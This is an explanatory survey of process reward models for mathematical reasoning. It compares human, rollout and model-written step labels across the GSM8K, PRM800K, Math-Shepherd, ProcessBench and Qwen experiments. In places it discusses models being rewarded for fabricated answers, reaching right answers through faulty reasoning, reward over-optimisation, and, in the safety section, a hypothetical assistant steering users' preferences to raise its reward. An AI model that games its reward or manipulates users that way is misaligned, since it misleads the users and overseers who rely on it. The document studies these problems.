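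A perfect grader would still check only what the rubric lists. If the response about the feverish baby met all four criteria and also recommended a dangerous dose of another medicine, it would score 1.0. Two responses that meet the same criteria get the same reward, so training does not favour the safer one. It can even reinforce an error the rubric doesn't list, if that error helps to meet a criterion. For example, a rubric that asks for a specific dose rewards a model for making one up when it should first have asked how much the child weighs.

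Pitfalls cover only those errors that the rubric's writer foresaw. Like preference labels, the list of pitfalls goes out of date as the model changes, and someone has to read the model's outputs to find what is missing.

Rubrics may also reward thoroughness too much. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's September 2024 tests, physicians who wrote answers without a model's help scored lowest on HealthBench. The models may have given better advice, or the physicians may have written short replies that left out items on a long rubric. A high average score can also hide a serious omission. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that HealthBench scores fell by a third when only a model's worst responses counted, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

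The method also assumes that the person writing the criteria knows what a right answer contains. Physicians know this for a question about a fever in a small baby. A rubric written in advance for a new mathematical proof can require a complete and rigorous argument, but someone or something still has to follow the steps to check whether the proof meets that requirement.

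## Human step labels in mathematics: the GSM8K and PRM800K experiments

In two experiments, paid annotators checked a model's mathematics step by step, and the results seem to conflict. In 2022 DeepMind found that models trained with feedback on their reasoning got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on their final answers. In 2023 OpenAI found that a reward model trained on step labels was clearly better at picking out right answers than one trained on final answers. Newer models have already surpassed the scores in both experiments, so the comparisons between methods now matter more than the scores.

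### 2022: marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose whole-number answers are easy for a program to check. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake, if any. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it.

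At first the researchers also asked annotators to rewrite the bad step. They stopped because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some annotators followed the reference solution too closely even when the model had taken a different but valid route, and the researchers could not easily measure agreement between rewritten steps.

Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entrance test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. Three researchers had independently picked the same step in each of the four solutions. The researchers also had 20 per cent of the training problems labelled twice, and discarded the work of four annotators whose agreement with others was below 75 per cent. This removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

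On the training data, the remaining annotators agreed about the first mistake 92 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same items to decide whom to drop. Agreement was weaker when annotators judged whether solutions with right answers were sound throughout, at 87 per cent with a kappa of only 0.34. That kappa implies that they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance, because most of the solutions were sound. The researchers thought that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while a mistake that still leads to the right answer can be subtle. Annotators were therefore less reliable on solutions with right answers, which is where step labels can add most to an answer check.

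### Similar answers, different reasoning

Every model in the DeepMind experiment started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The most outcome-based policy began with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. A more process-based policy learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K.

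The researchers then used reward models (ORMs or PRMs) to select among 96 finished solutions at test time, or to select the solutions on which the policy trained. To train a policy with the PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step from the policy, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and repeated this until the solution was complete.

The table gives two error rates for each combination. The rate in the last column covers only solutions with correct answers, and annotators estimated it from 200 of these solutions per model.

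| What the policy trained on | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
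| Its own solutions chosen by the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own chosen by the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then its own chosen by the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the 96 solutions. With this method, both policies in the first two rows would solve about 770 of 1,000 problems. But about 150 of the outcome-trained policy's correct answers would come from faulty reasoning, compared with about 90 for the policy that imitated people. A developer who cares only about answers would still have reason to choose outcome feedback, because it needed one to four tokens of human input per problem, while written solutions needed hundreds.

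Uesato and colleagues report that they reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. The 14.0 per cent comes from earlier work with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that received worked examples in its prompt and no further training. The 3.4 per cent comes from a policy trained first to imitate human solutions and then on an ORM's choices. That ORM was trained without human step labels, so the reduction is not an effect of such labels.

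An ORM can improve reasoning because it seems to learn whether each step is correct, although its training labels record only whether the final answer is. Across all steps in an annotated set, its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85 per cent of the time and the final-answer labels only 77 per cent. The researchers suspected that recognising a wrong step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They concluded that low reasoning error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it, but warned that this imitation may be limited to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

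Human step labels brought little detectable improvement. Choosing solutions with the PRM instead of the ORM reduced wrong answers from 14.8 to 14.1 per cent, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems, and faulty reasoning from 4.4 to 3.5 per cent, a difference of about two of 200 solutions. Disagreement between annotators was larger than these differences. In the sample from the policy with 3.4 per cent faulty reasoning, one annotator or the other rejected 6.8 per cent of solutions, but they never both rejected the same one. The PRM had also learned from final answers, because the researchers had too few step labels to train it from scratch and started it as a copy of the ORM.

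The reward models made less difference when they were used only to train the policy, not to choose among its solutions. When the policy gave a single solution, training on the PRM's choices lowered the rate of wrong answers from 41.1 to 34.4 per cent, and training on the ORM's choices lowered it to 31.2 per cent.

Better reasoning helped when a model could decline to answer. When the policy that imitated people refused the 30 per cent of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its wrong answers fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, a fivefold reduction, compared with threefold for the policy trained only on right answers. The researchers suggested that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when sound steps and right answers occur together.

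### 2023: labelling 75,000 solutions

The OpenAI experiment used MATH, a much harder set of problems. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that the best models had solved 6.9 per cent of MATH when it was released. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained to put each step on its own line.

Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Lightman and colleagues required a neutral step to be correct, reasonable and appropriate to its place in the solution, with only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress. Every other step was negative, even a correct one that a reader would struggle to check, so the PRM was trained partly on clarity.

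Annotators received the final answer but no reference solution. The researchers thought the answer would help people notice their own misunderstandings, while a full solution might bias them towards one method.

Before the main phase, every annotator labelled 30 solutions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time could continue. In each later round, the researchers hid another 10 to 20 such problems among the ordinary work. They used the results to remove annotators whose labels had become less accurate and to write teaching material about common mistakes. They did not report how often annotators agreed with each other, so the quality of the final labels is harder to compare with DeepMind's.

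In the first phase of collection, annotators judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from one of the positive steps. They spent much of their time on long, dull solutions whose steps were reasonable but made no progress. The researchers therefore switched to complete solutions written in advance, and the first phase supplied only about 5 per cent of the labels.

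Annotators made 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and OpenAI released the whole set as PRM800K. For training, the researchers left out labels from quality checks and unfinished work, leaving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To have enough training problems, they moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into the training set and kept the other 500 for testing.

### Choosing convincing wrong answers

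An annotator's time is largely wasted on a solution whose error the PRM already detects. Suppose a step is wrong and the PRM gives it a 0.05 probability of being correct. A negative label then produces a loss of −log 0.95, or about 0.05, and the PRM barely changes. If the PRM had given the step a probability of 0.95, the loss would be −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

The researchers could not know in advance which steps would have such high losses, but they could find solutions likely to contain such a step. They sampled many solutions to each problem, used a program to find those with wrong answers, and sent annotators the ones that the current PRM scored highest. Each of these had at least one mistake that the PRM had probably overlooked. The researchers did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout, whereas the policy had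 changed during Anthropic's and Meta's weekly rounds.

This selection skewed the dataset towards solutions with wrong answers. Only 13.2 per cent of solutions in the main phase ended in a right answer, but annotators judged 74.1 per cent of individual steps correct, because most solutions have some correct steps before the first mistake.

Repeating the full collection with randomly chosen solutions would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit of selecting solutions in a smaller experiment, with their best PRM in place of annotators. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers filled 80 per cent of the new training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. From the slopes of the fitted trends, they estimated that selected solutions were about 2.6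 times as efficient as random ones. If the same held for the human labels, 75,000 selected solutions would be as useful for training as about 195,000 random ones.

It is uncertain whether the improvement from selecting solutions held. In the small experiment, the researchers also tried retraining the selecting model between rounds, as they had done in the full collection. The process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting reward models were no better. The largest selected dataset also fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because taking 200 solutions out of 1,000 limited how selective the model could be. In his talk, Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

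The method also needs an answer key so that a program can pick out the wrong solutions among those the PRM scores highest. Without a key, annotators would spend some of their time confirming good solutions.

### From step scores to a solution score

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores:

score = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

Here p(i) is the probability, according to the PRM, that step i is correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 scores 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. If one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.98⁹ × 0.3, or 0.25, whereas the average would fall only from 0.98 to 0.91.

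Annotators stopped at the first negative step, so every label describes a step that followed only acceptable ones. Each p(i) can therefore be read as the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, even though the steps depend on one another. This assumes that the PRM's probabilities are accurate, but the researchers found that they were slightly biased towards "correct".

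Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.98 scores only 0.67, although none of its steps looks more doubtful than those of the ten-step solution. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this but ignores the number of doubtful steps. In practice the choice made little difference. When neutral steps were counted as correct, 78.2 per cent of the test problems were solved using the product and 77.6 per cent using the minimum. When they were counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4 and 77.8 per cent.

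### Results on the 500 test problems

The model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each method chose one. A program then checked its final answer. Lightman and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% |

The PRM thus solved 391 problems, 29 more than the ORM and 43 more than a vote that used no reward model. Its lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased. A larger pool contains more right answers to rare problems, but also more wrong answers that happen to score well. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not. This decline is over-optimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured with preference labels.

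The PRM could still accept convincing mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a solution step that counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, out of 30 possible outcomes. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either one, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

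The comparison at this scale did not isolate the effect of the labels, because the ORM and the PRM trained on different solutions. The ORM trained on 100 randomly chosen solutions to each problem, over ten times as many as the PRM, but the researchers chose the PRM's solutions to expose its weaknesses. They could not train an ORM on the PRM's solutions alone because so few of them had correct answers, and adding them to the ORM's random solutions did not improve it. Lightman explained in his talk that the researchers also had only one chance to train the large PRM, because collecting a million labels was so expensive.

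### A controlled comparison with a model as labeller

To compare the kinds of feedback directly, Lightman and colleagues used small models that had received about 200 times less computation in pretraining. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways. The large PRM took the annotators' place for two of these:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
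| Steps judged by the large PRM | Which steps are correct, up to the first mistake |
| Whole solution judged by the large PRM | Correct only if the PRM accepts every step |
| Final-answer check | Correct if the answer matches the key |

The researchers trained small reward models on each set of labels and had them choose among 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next, and those trained on answer checks did worst.

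The comparison separates two possible advantages of step labels. The large PRM's whole-solution labels did better than the answer check because the large PRM rejects at least some of the faulty solutions that reach the right answer. Step labels did better still, which must be because they show where the mistake is, since the same PRM produced both kinds of label for the same solutions.

The location of a mistake provides a lot of information, especially on hard problems. Suppose that 95 per cent of a model's solutions are wrong, that each has ten steps, and that the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them. The developer then learns almost nothing from being told that a solution is wrong. On average, a right-or-wrong verdict provides 0.29 bits of information, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. The position of the first mistake, or its absence, provides 3.4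 bits. An ORM has to infer the position by comparing many solutions, which is why Lightman thought that far more data might close the rest of the gap.

Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on how much money and effort each label takes. For the same number of solutions, step labels provide more information. But when the problems have an answer key, a developer could spend the annotators' wages on computing power instead and check far more solutions. Without a key, a person has to look for a mistake to decide whether a solution is right, and marking where the mistake is takes almost no extra effort. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake partly so that the two kinds of human label would take similar effort.

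The small experiment also measured the value of step labels from a model, the large PRM, rather than from annotators. The large PRM was trained on human labels but still made mistakes, and the researchers had to set a threshold, so they treated a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20 per cent chance of being negative. The final test did not depend on the PRM's judgement, however, because a program checked the chosen answers against the answer key.

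### Fresh exam questions

Some MATH problems and their solutions appear on public websites, so GPT-4 might have seen them in pretraining. The researchers tried to remove them from the mathematical text they added to its training, but could not rule out reworded copies. They therefore also tested the large reward models on recent American exams, published after the pretraining data had been collected. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams in three subjects, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions:

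| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on all four exams, including two in subjects for which it had no step labels. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. But each exam was small. The PRM beat the ORM by three or four questions on the AMC, and beat majority voting by two in physics. The results are good evidence that the PRM had not merely memorised MATH, but weaker evidence about how well step labels carry over to other sciences. All the exam problems were short and had definite answers.

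### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The conflict is smaller than it appears, because DeepMind's best-known comparison was between a policy that imitated human solutions and one trained on its own correct answers, with no PRM involved. DeepMind also compared a PRM with an ORM and found differences too small to matter. The PRM was slightly better at choosing among finished solutions, and the ORM was slightly better when the reward model had also been used to train the policy.

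Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of feedback. DeepMind's PRM had step labels for 1,560 solutions, and OpenAI had labels for about 48 times as many. DeepMind's ORM trained on about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 problems. In OpenAI's small experiment, a reward model trained on a few step-labelled solutions per problem did about as well as one trained on many answer-checked solutions, and it did better when it had enough step-labelled solutions. DeepMind's near-tie is consistent with that trend.

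Uesato and colleagues say that outcome feedback needed less supervision, while Lightman and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that process feedback needed less data. The two teams are counting different things. Outcome feedback needed only one short reference answer per problem, which a program could reuse for every solution. The PRM was trained on far fewer solutions, but a person had to read each one, and its training also built on what the ORM had already learned.

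The model's ability does not seem to be the main reason, since step labels also helped OpenAI's small models, but the difficulty of the problems might be. Both of OpenAI's comparisons used MATH, and nobody repeated them on GSM8K with a comparable number of step labels. If an ORM can learn to spot bad steps in simple word problems from answer checks alone, human step labels add little. Harder problems need longer solutions, in which a mistake is harder to locate, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that solutions with right answers and bad reasoning may be unusually common in MATH. More labels and harder problems could each explain part of the difference, and the two experiments cannot separate their effects.

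### The safety argument

Both teams also had a reason to want process feedback whether or not it helped models solve more problems. A model rewarded for results may get them in a way that nobody intended or understands. If people approve each step instead, training favours methods that people can follow and accept. Lightman and colleagues argue that this makes process feedback "inherently safer", because it rewards the desired behaviour directly instead of using results as a stand-in.

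Uesato and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If its reward is their overall satisfaction, it could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, a later change in a user's preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence users, but training would not encourage it to do so. This argument holds only if reviewers ignore an action's results when they judge it, because approving whatever worked is a form of outcome feedback.

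Safer methods often perform worse, and this loss of performance, called an "alignment tax", gives developers a reason to avoid them. OpenAI's researchers claimed that process feedback had a negative alignment tax because it also increased the number of problems solved. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limits the claim to "at least in the math domain". The tax does not include the price of the 800,000 labels, which later led other developers to look for cheaper ways to label steps.

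The OpenAI experiment tested only part of this argument. The PRM chose among solutions that a fixed model had written. OpenAI did not train any model on the PRM's scores, so the experiment could not show whether rewarding approved steps makes a model reason more honestly or teaches it to write faulty steps that the PRM accepts. The bag problem shows that such steps occurred even without this training. OpenAI also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. A PRM that picked more right answers probably picked better reasoning too, but nobody reported how many faulty steps those solutions contained.

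DeepMind did train policies and count faulty steps. Its results support part of the argument, since policies trained only on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. However, a policy trained on an ORM's choices reasoned roughly as well as one trained on a PRM's, so the benefit did not depend on people approving the steps. Whenever a reward model had been used to train the policy, a reward model also chose the solutions that annotators checked, so some of the improvement may come from that selection rather than from better reasoning by the policy.

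Both experiments used mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers already discourages most bad steps. Neither tested the case the argument is about, a task in which bad behaviour earns a higher reward. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to differ more in other settings, for example where manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. They also noted that a written solution may not describe the computation that produced the answer, so approving the steps may not amount to approving that computation.

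The argument is also most attractive for work that people find hard to judge, but both teams made judging easier by giving DeepMind's annotators a full reference solution and OpenAI's the final answer. Someone assessing a new proof or a plan for a computer chip has neither. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can score a chip layout by measuring its area and power use, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. In other work, steps are easier to judge than the final result, as in a project they cite on summarising whole books. Annotators judged summaries of short passages, which the model then combined, because asking people to read a book for every label would have cost too much.

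## Qwen's process reward models: human, computed and model-written step labels

Few developers could pay people to label steps on the scale of OpenAI's PRM800K. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead computed the labels by testing whether a model could still reach the right answer from each step. Alibaba's Qwen team later tried this method and found that process reward models trained on these labels were good at choosing answers but poor at finding mistakes.

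### Labels from eight continuations

To label the third step of a solution, the researchers gave a language model, the "completer", the problem and the first three steps. The completer finished the solution eight times, and a program compared each final answer with the answer key. If three of the eight answers are right, the step can receive either of two labels:

soft label = 3 / 8 = 0.375

hard label = "correct", because at least one continuation reached the right answer

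During training, the soft label moves the PRM's score for that step towards 0.375, while the hard label moves it towards 1. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on hard labels for about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

Both labels measure the completer's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the completer corrects the mistake or if the mistake doesn't affect the answer. For example, most continuations of the face-mask solution would probably still end at 12 after the line about "2 days in a day". A correct step gets a bad label if the completer makes a mistake later.

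Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent, so the hard label will usually be "correct". Now suppose the problem is very hard, and the completer solves it from a correct step only one time in twenty. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, and the hard label is then "incorrect". Running more continuations makes the second error less common but the first more common.

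Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels based on four continuations per step matched 86 per cent of their judgements. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and they suspected that more wrong steps were being labelled correct. Larger completers gave better labels, but this did not hold on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human ones in PRM800K's test set and found them only 61 to 67 per cent accurate across seven Qwen completers. A general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematical one with 1.5 billion. Stronger completers fail less often after a right step, but they can also reach the right answer more often after a wrong one.

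In best-of-256 selection on MATH, the Math-Shepherd PRM nevertheless chose the correct answer more often than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues pointed out that the Math-Shepherd dataset was four times as large, and that PRM800K's solutions, written by GPT-4, differed from those of the Llama models they tested.

On solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, their PRM beat an ORM by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH. The researchers took this as a sign that step labels help more on harder problems, which could explain why DeepMind and OpenAI had reached different results. But accuracy with the ORM was already 91.8 per cent on GSM8K, so the PRM's smaller gain there removed about 17 per cent of the remaining errors, compared with 7 per cent on MATH. The effect of difficulty therefore remains uncertain.

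### ProcessBench: experts mark the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a PRM can find mistakes, whereas best-of-N tests whether it picks right answers. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, and the task is to locate the first wrong step or conclude that there is none.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and passed an examination and a tutorial, but they still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, as DeepMind had done. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30 per cent of the total. They also discarded the few solutions in which annotators found no mistake although the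 final answer was wrong.

The table covers the solutions that remained:

| Source of the problems | Solutions | First three annotators agreed, solutions with an error | First three annotators agreed, solutions without one | Right answers that contained a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
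| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels look more consistent, as it did for Nvidia. But three matching judgements out of five mean more here than in Nvidia's choices between two responses, where at least three of five must match. A typical Omni-MATH solution has about eight steps, which gives an annotator nine possible answers, so three of five people answering at random would agree only about 10 per cent of the time. Annotators could still share a mistake, particularly since they all saw the same reference solution. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have come from especially hard problems.

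More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step that a check of the final answer would have missed (last column).

The benchmark's score, F1, combines the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first error with the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A PRM trained on PRM800K found 29.8 per cent of the errors in Omni-MATH and accepted 86.3 per cent of the sound solutions, so

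F1 = 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3

A PRM that accepted everything would score 0.

### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from people, rollouts and a judge model. The judge, a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, read 860,000 solutions that already had rollout labels and marked every step again. The researchers tested each PRM by best-of-8 on seven sets of problems and by its average F1 on ProcessBench:

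| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, though it had the fewest training examples. Those labels, from PRM800K, cover only MATH problems, but their advantage over Qwen's rollout labels was larger on the two Olympiad-level sets than on MATH. On GSM8K, the model trained on rollout labels did better, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2.

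The PRMs failed in different ways. On OlympiadBench, the one trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 41.3 per cent of the sound solutions, compared with 87.3 per cent for the one trained on human labels, perhaps because it had learned that steps in hard problems seldom lead to a right answer. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1 per cent of sound solutions but found only 24.7 per cent of the errors, probably because the judge had missed many errors.

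The comparison does not isolate the value of human judgement, because only the judge's labels and those computed from Qwen's rollouts cover the same solutions. The human labels in PRM800K cover different solutions, which OpenAI had mostly selected for convincing mistakes. That selection may account for some of PRM800K's advantage.

### Why best-of-N alone misleads

The best-of-8 results would have led a developer to prefer Qwen's rollout labels to human ones. But only 1.6 percentage points separated the four PRMs, and majority voting scored higher than all of them, at 66.2 per cent. Perfect selection would have reached 74.7 per cent.

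Best-of-N can also penalise a PRM for detecting an error. Suppose that one of eight solutions reaches the right answer through a false step, and the other seven reach wrong answers. A PRM that detects the false step may choose one of the seven and fail the problem, while a PRM that misses it may choose the eighth and be marked correct. PRMs often miss such steps. In 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and a wrong step, Zhang and colleagues found that the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 1.2 per cent of cases, and the PRM trained on human labels in 28.2 per cent.

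Tuning a PRM for best-of-N may turn it into something close to an ORM. Four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen.

The result also depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Multiplying them, as OpenAI did, suits a PRM that predicts whether each step is correct. A PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If the estimate is 0.5 after each of four steps, the product is 0.06, although the estimated chance of success is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others.

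These objections matter less to a developer who only wants right answers. That developer can use whichever PRM selects the most right answers, which best-of-N measures directly. But a good best-of-N result is not evidence that the PRM has checked the reasoning.

### Consensus filtering

Rollouts and judge models make different kinds of mistake, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 examples. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

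An invented example shows why agreement helps. Suppose rollouts locate the first error correctly in 60 per cent of solutions and the judge does so in 70 per cent, independently of each other. Both are then right for 42 per cent of solutions and both wrong for 12 per cent. If they choose the same wrong step in only a tenth of the cases where both are wrong, the filter keeps 43 per cent of the solutions, and 97 per cent of the labels it keeps are right. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since both labellers were Qwen models. The filter cannot remove an error that both make in the same place, and it probably discards many of the hardest solutions.

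Hard and soft labels worked about equally well on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. A soft label of 0.375 on a correct step trains the PRM to score that step too low.

The Qwen team's released PRMs, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The judge model that helped filter their training data scored 61.2 when used to find the errors directly, lower than even the smaller PRM. No human annotators labelled steps for training, but the rollouts still needed answer keys.

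### Newer routes without human step labels

Researchers have since tried to repair rollout labels or replace them altogether.

**Noise-aware relabelling.** Xie and colleagues began with hard rollout labels on about a million steps. A judge model then looked for successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step in question, and the researchers counted these as failures. If three of eight continuations succeed and all three correct the step, its hard label changes to "incorrect".

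The judge's corrections deal with wrong steps from which the completer recovers. To correct the labels of right steps from which it fails, the researchers trained a PRM and compared its scores with the labels. Where the two differed by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score and trained again. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.9 gets a new label of 0.9. F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. The second stage assumes that a confident disagreement usually means a bad label, so retraining reinforces the PRM's mistake when the PRM is wrong instead.

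**Unsupervised PRMs.** Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor answer keys. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model gave to each sign. The score for placing the first error at step j is

score(j) = log p(minus after step j) + sum over earlier steps of log p(plus)

Suppose a solution has three steps, and their probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.10, at step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and at step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.11. The remaining 0.25 is the probability of no error. The best choice is therefore step 2.

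The researchers scored many solutions in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They trained a PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. That score could become very high if the PRM put the error at the same position in every solution, so the researchers had to correct for this. Their PRM's F1 averaged about 48 over ProcessBench's four sets, compared with 37 when the same language model scored each solution separately.

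Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at finding errors, but argue that it is competitive where PRMs are useful, including as a reward in reinforcement learning. In best-of-8 it scored 60.1 per cent, against 60.0 for a PRM trained on the human labels for the same solutions. But all the PRMs they tested scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so best-of-8 again did little to distinguish them.

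In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a method they call TIPS to train a model to judge solutions. The model reasons about a solution in writing, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. The idea is that checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, so training makes careful checking more common.

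The researchers derived a condition for this to work:

information about the steps in the written reasoning ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known

If the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss before the model reasons, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model's prediction after reasoning is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing every step label would still leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. This guarantee disappears if the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or if solutions often fail even when their steps are right.

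With only 3,200 solutions, TIPS raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2. That beat every other trained PRM in the comparison, as well as prompted GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenAI's older o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. The gain depended on written reasoning, since a version that output only labels gained just 0.7 points. Gains were smaller on tool-use tasks, where failure may come from an action the model never took rather than from a visibly wrong step.

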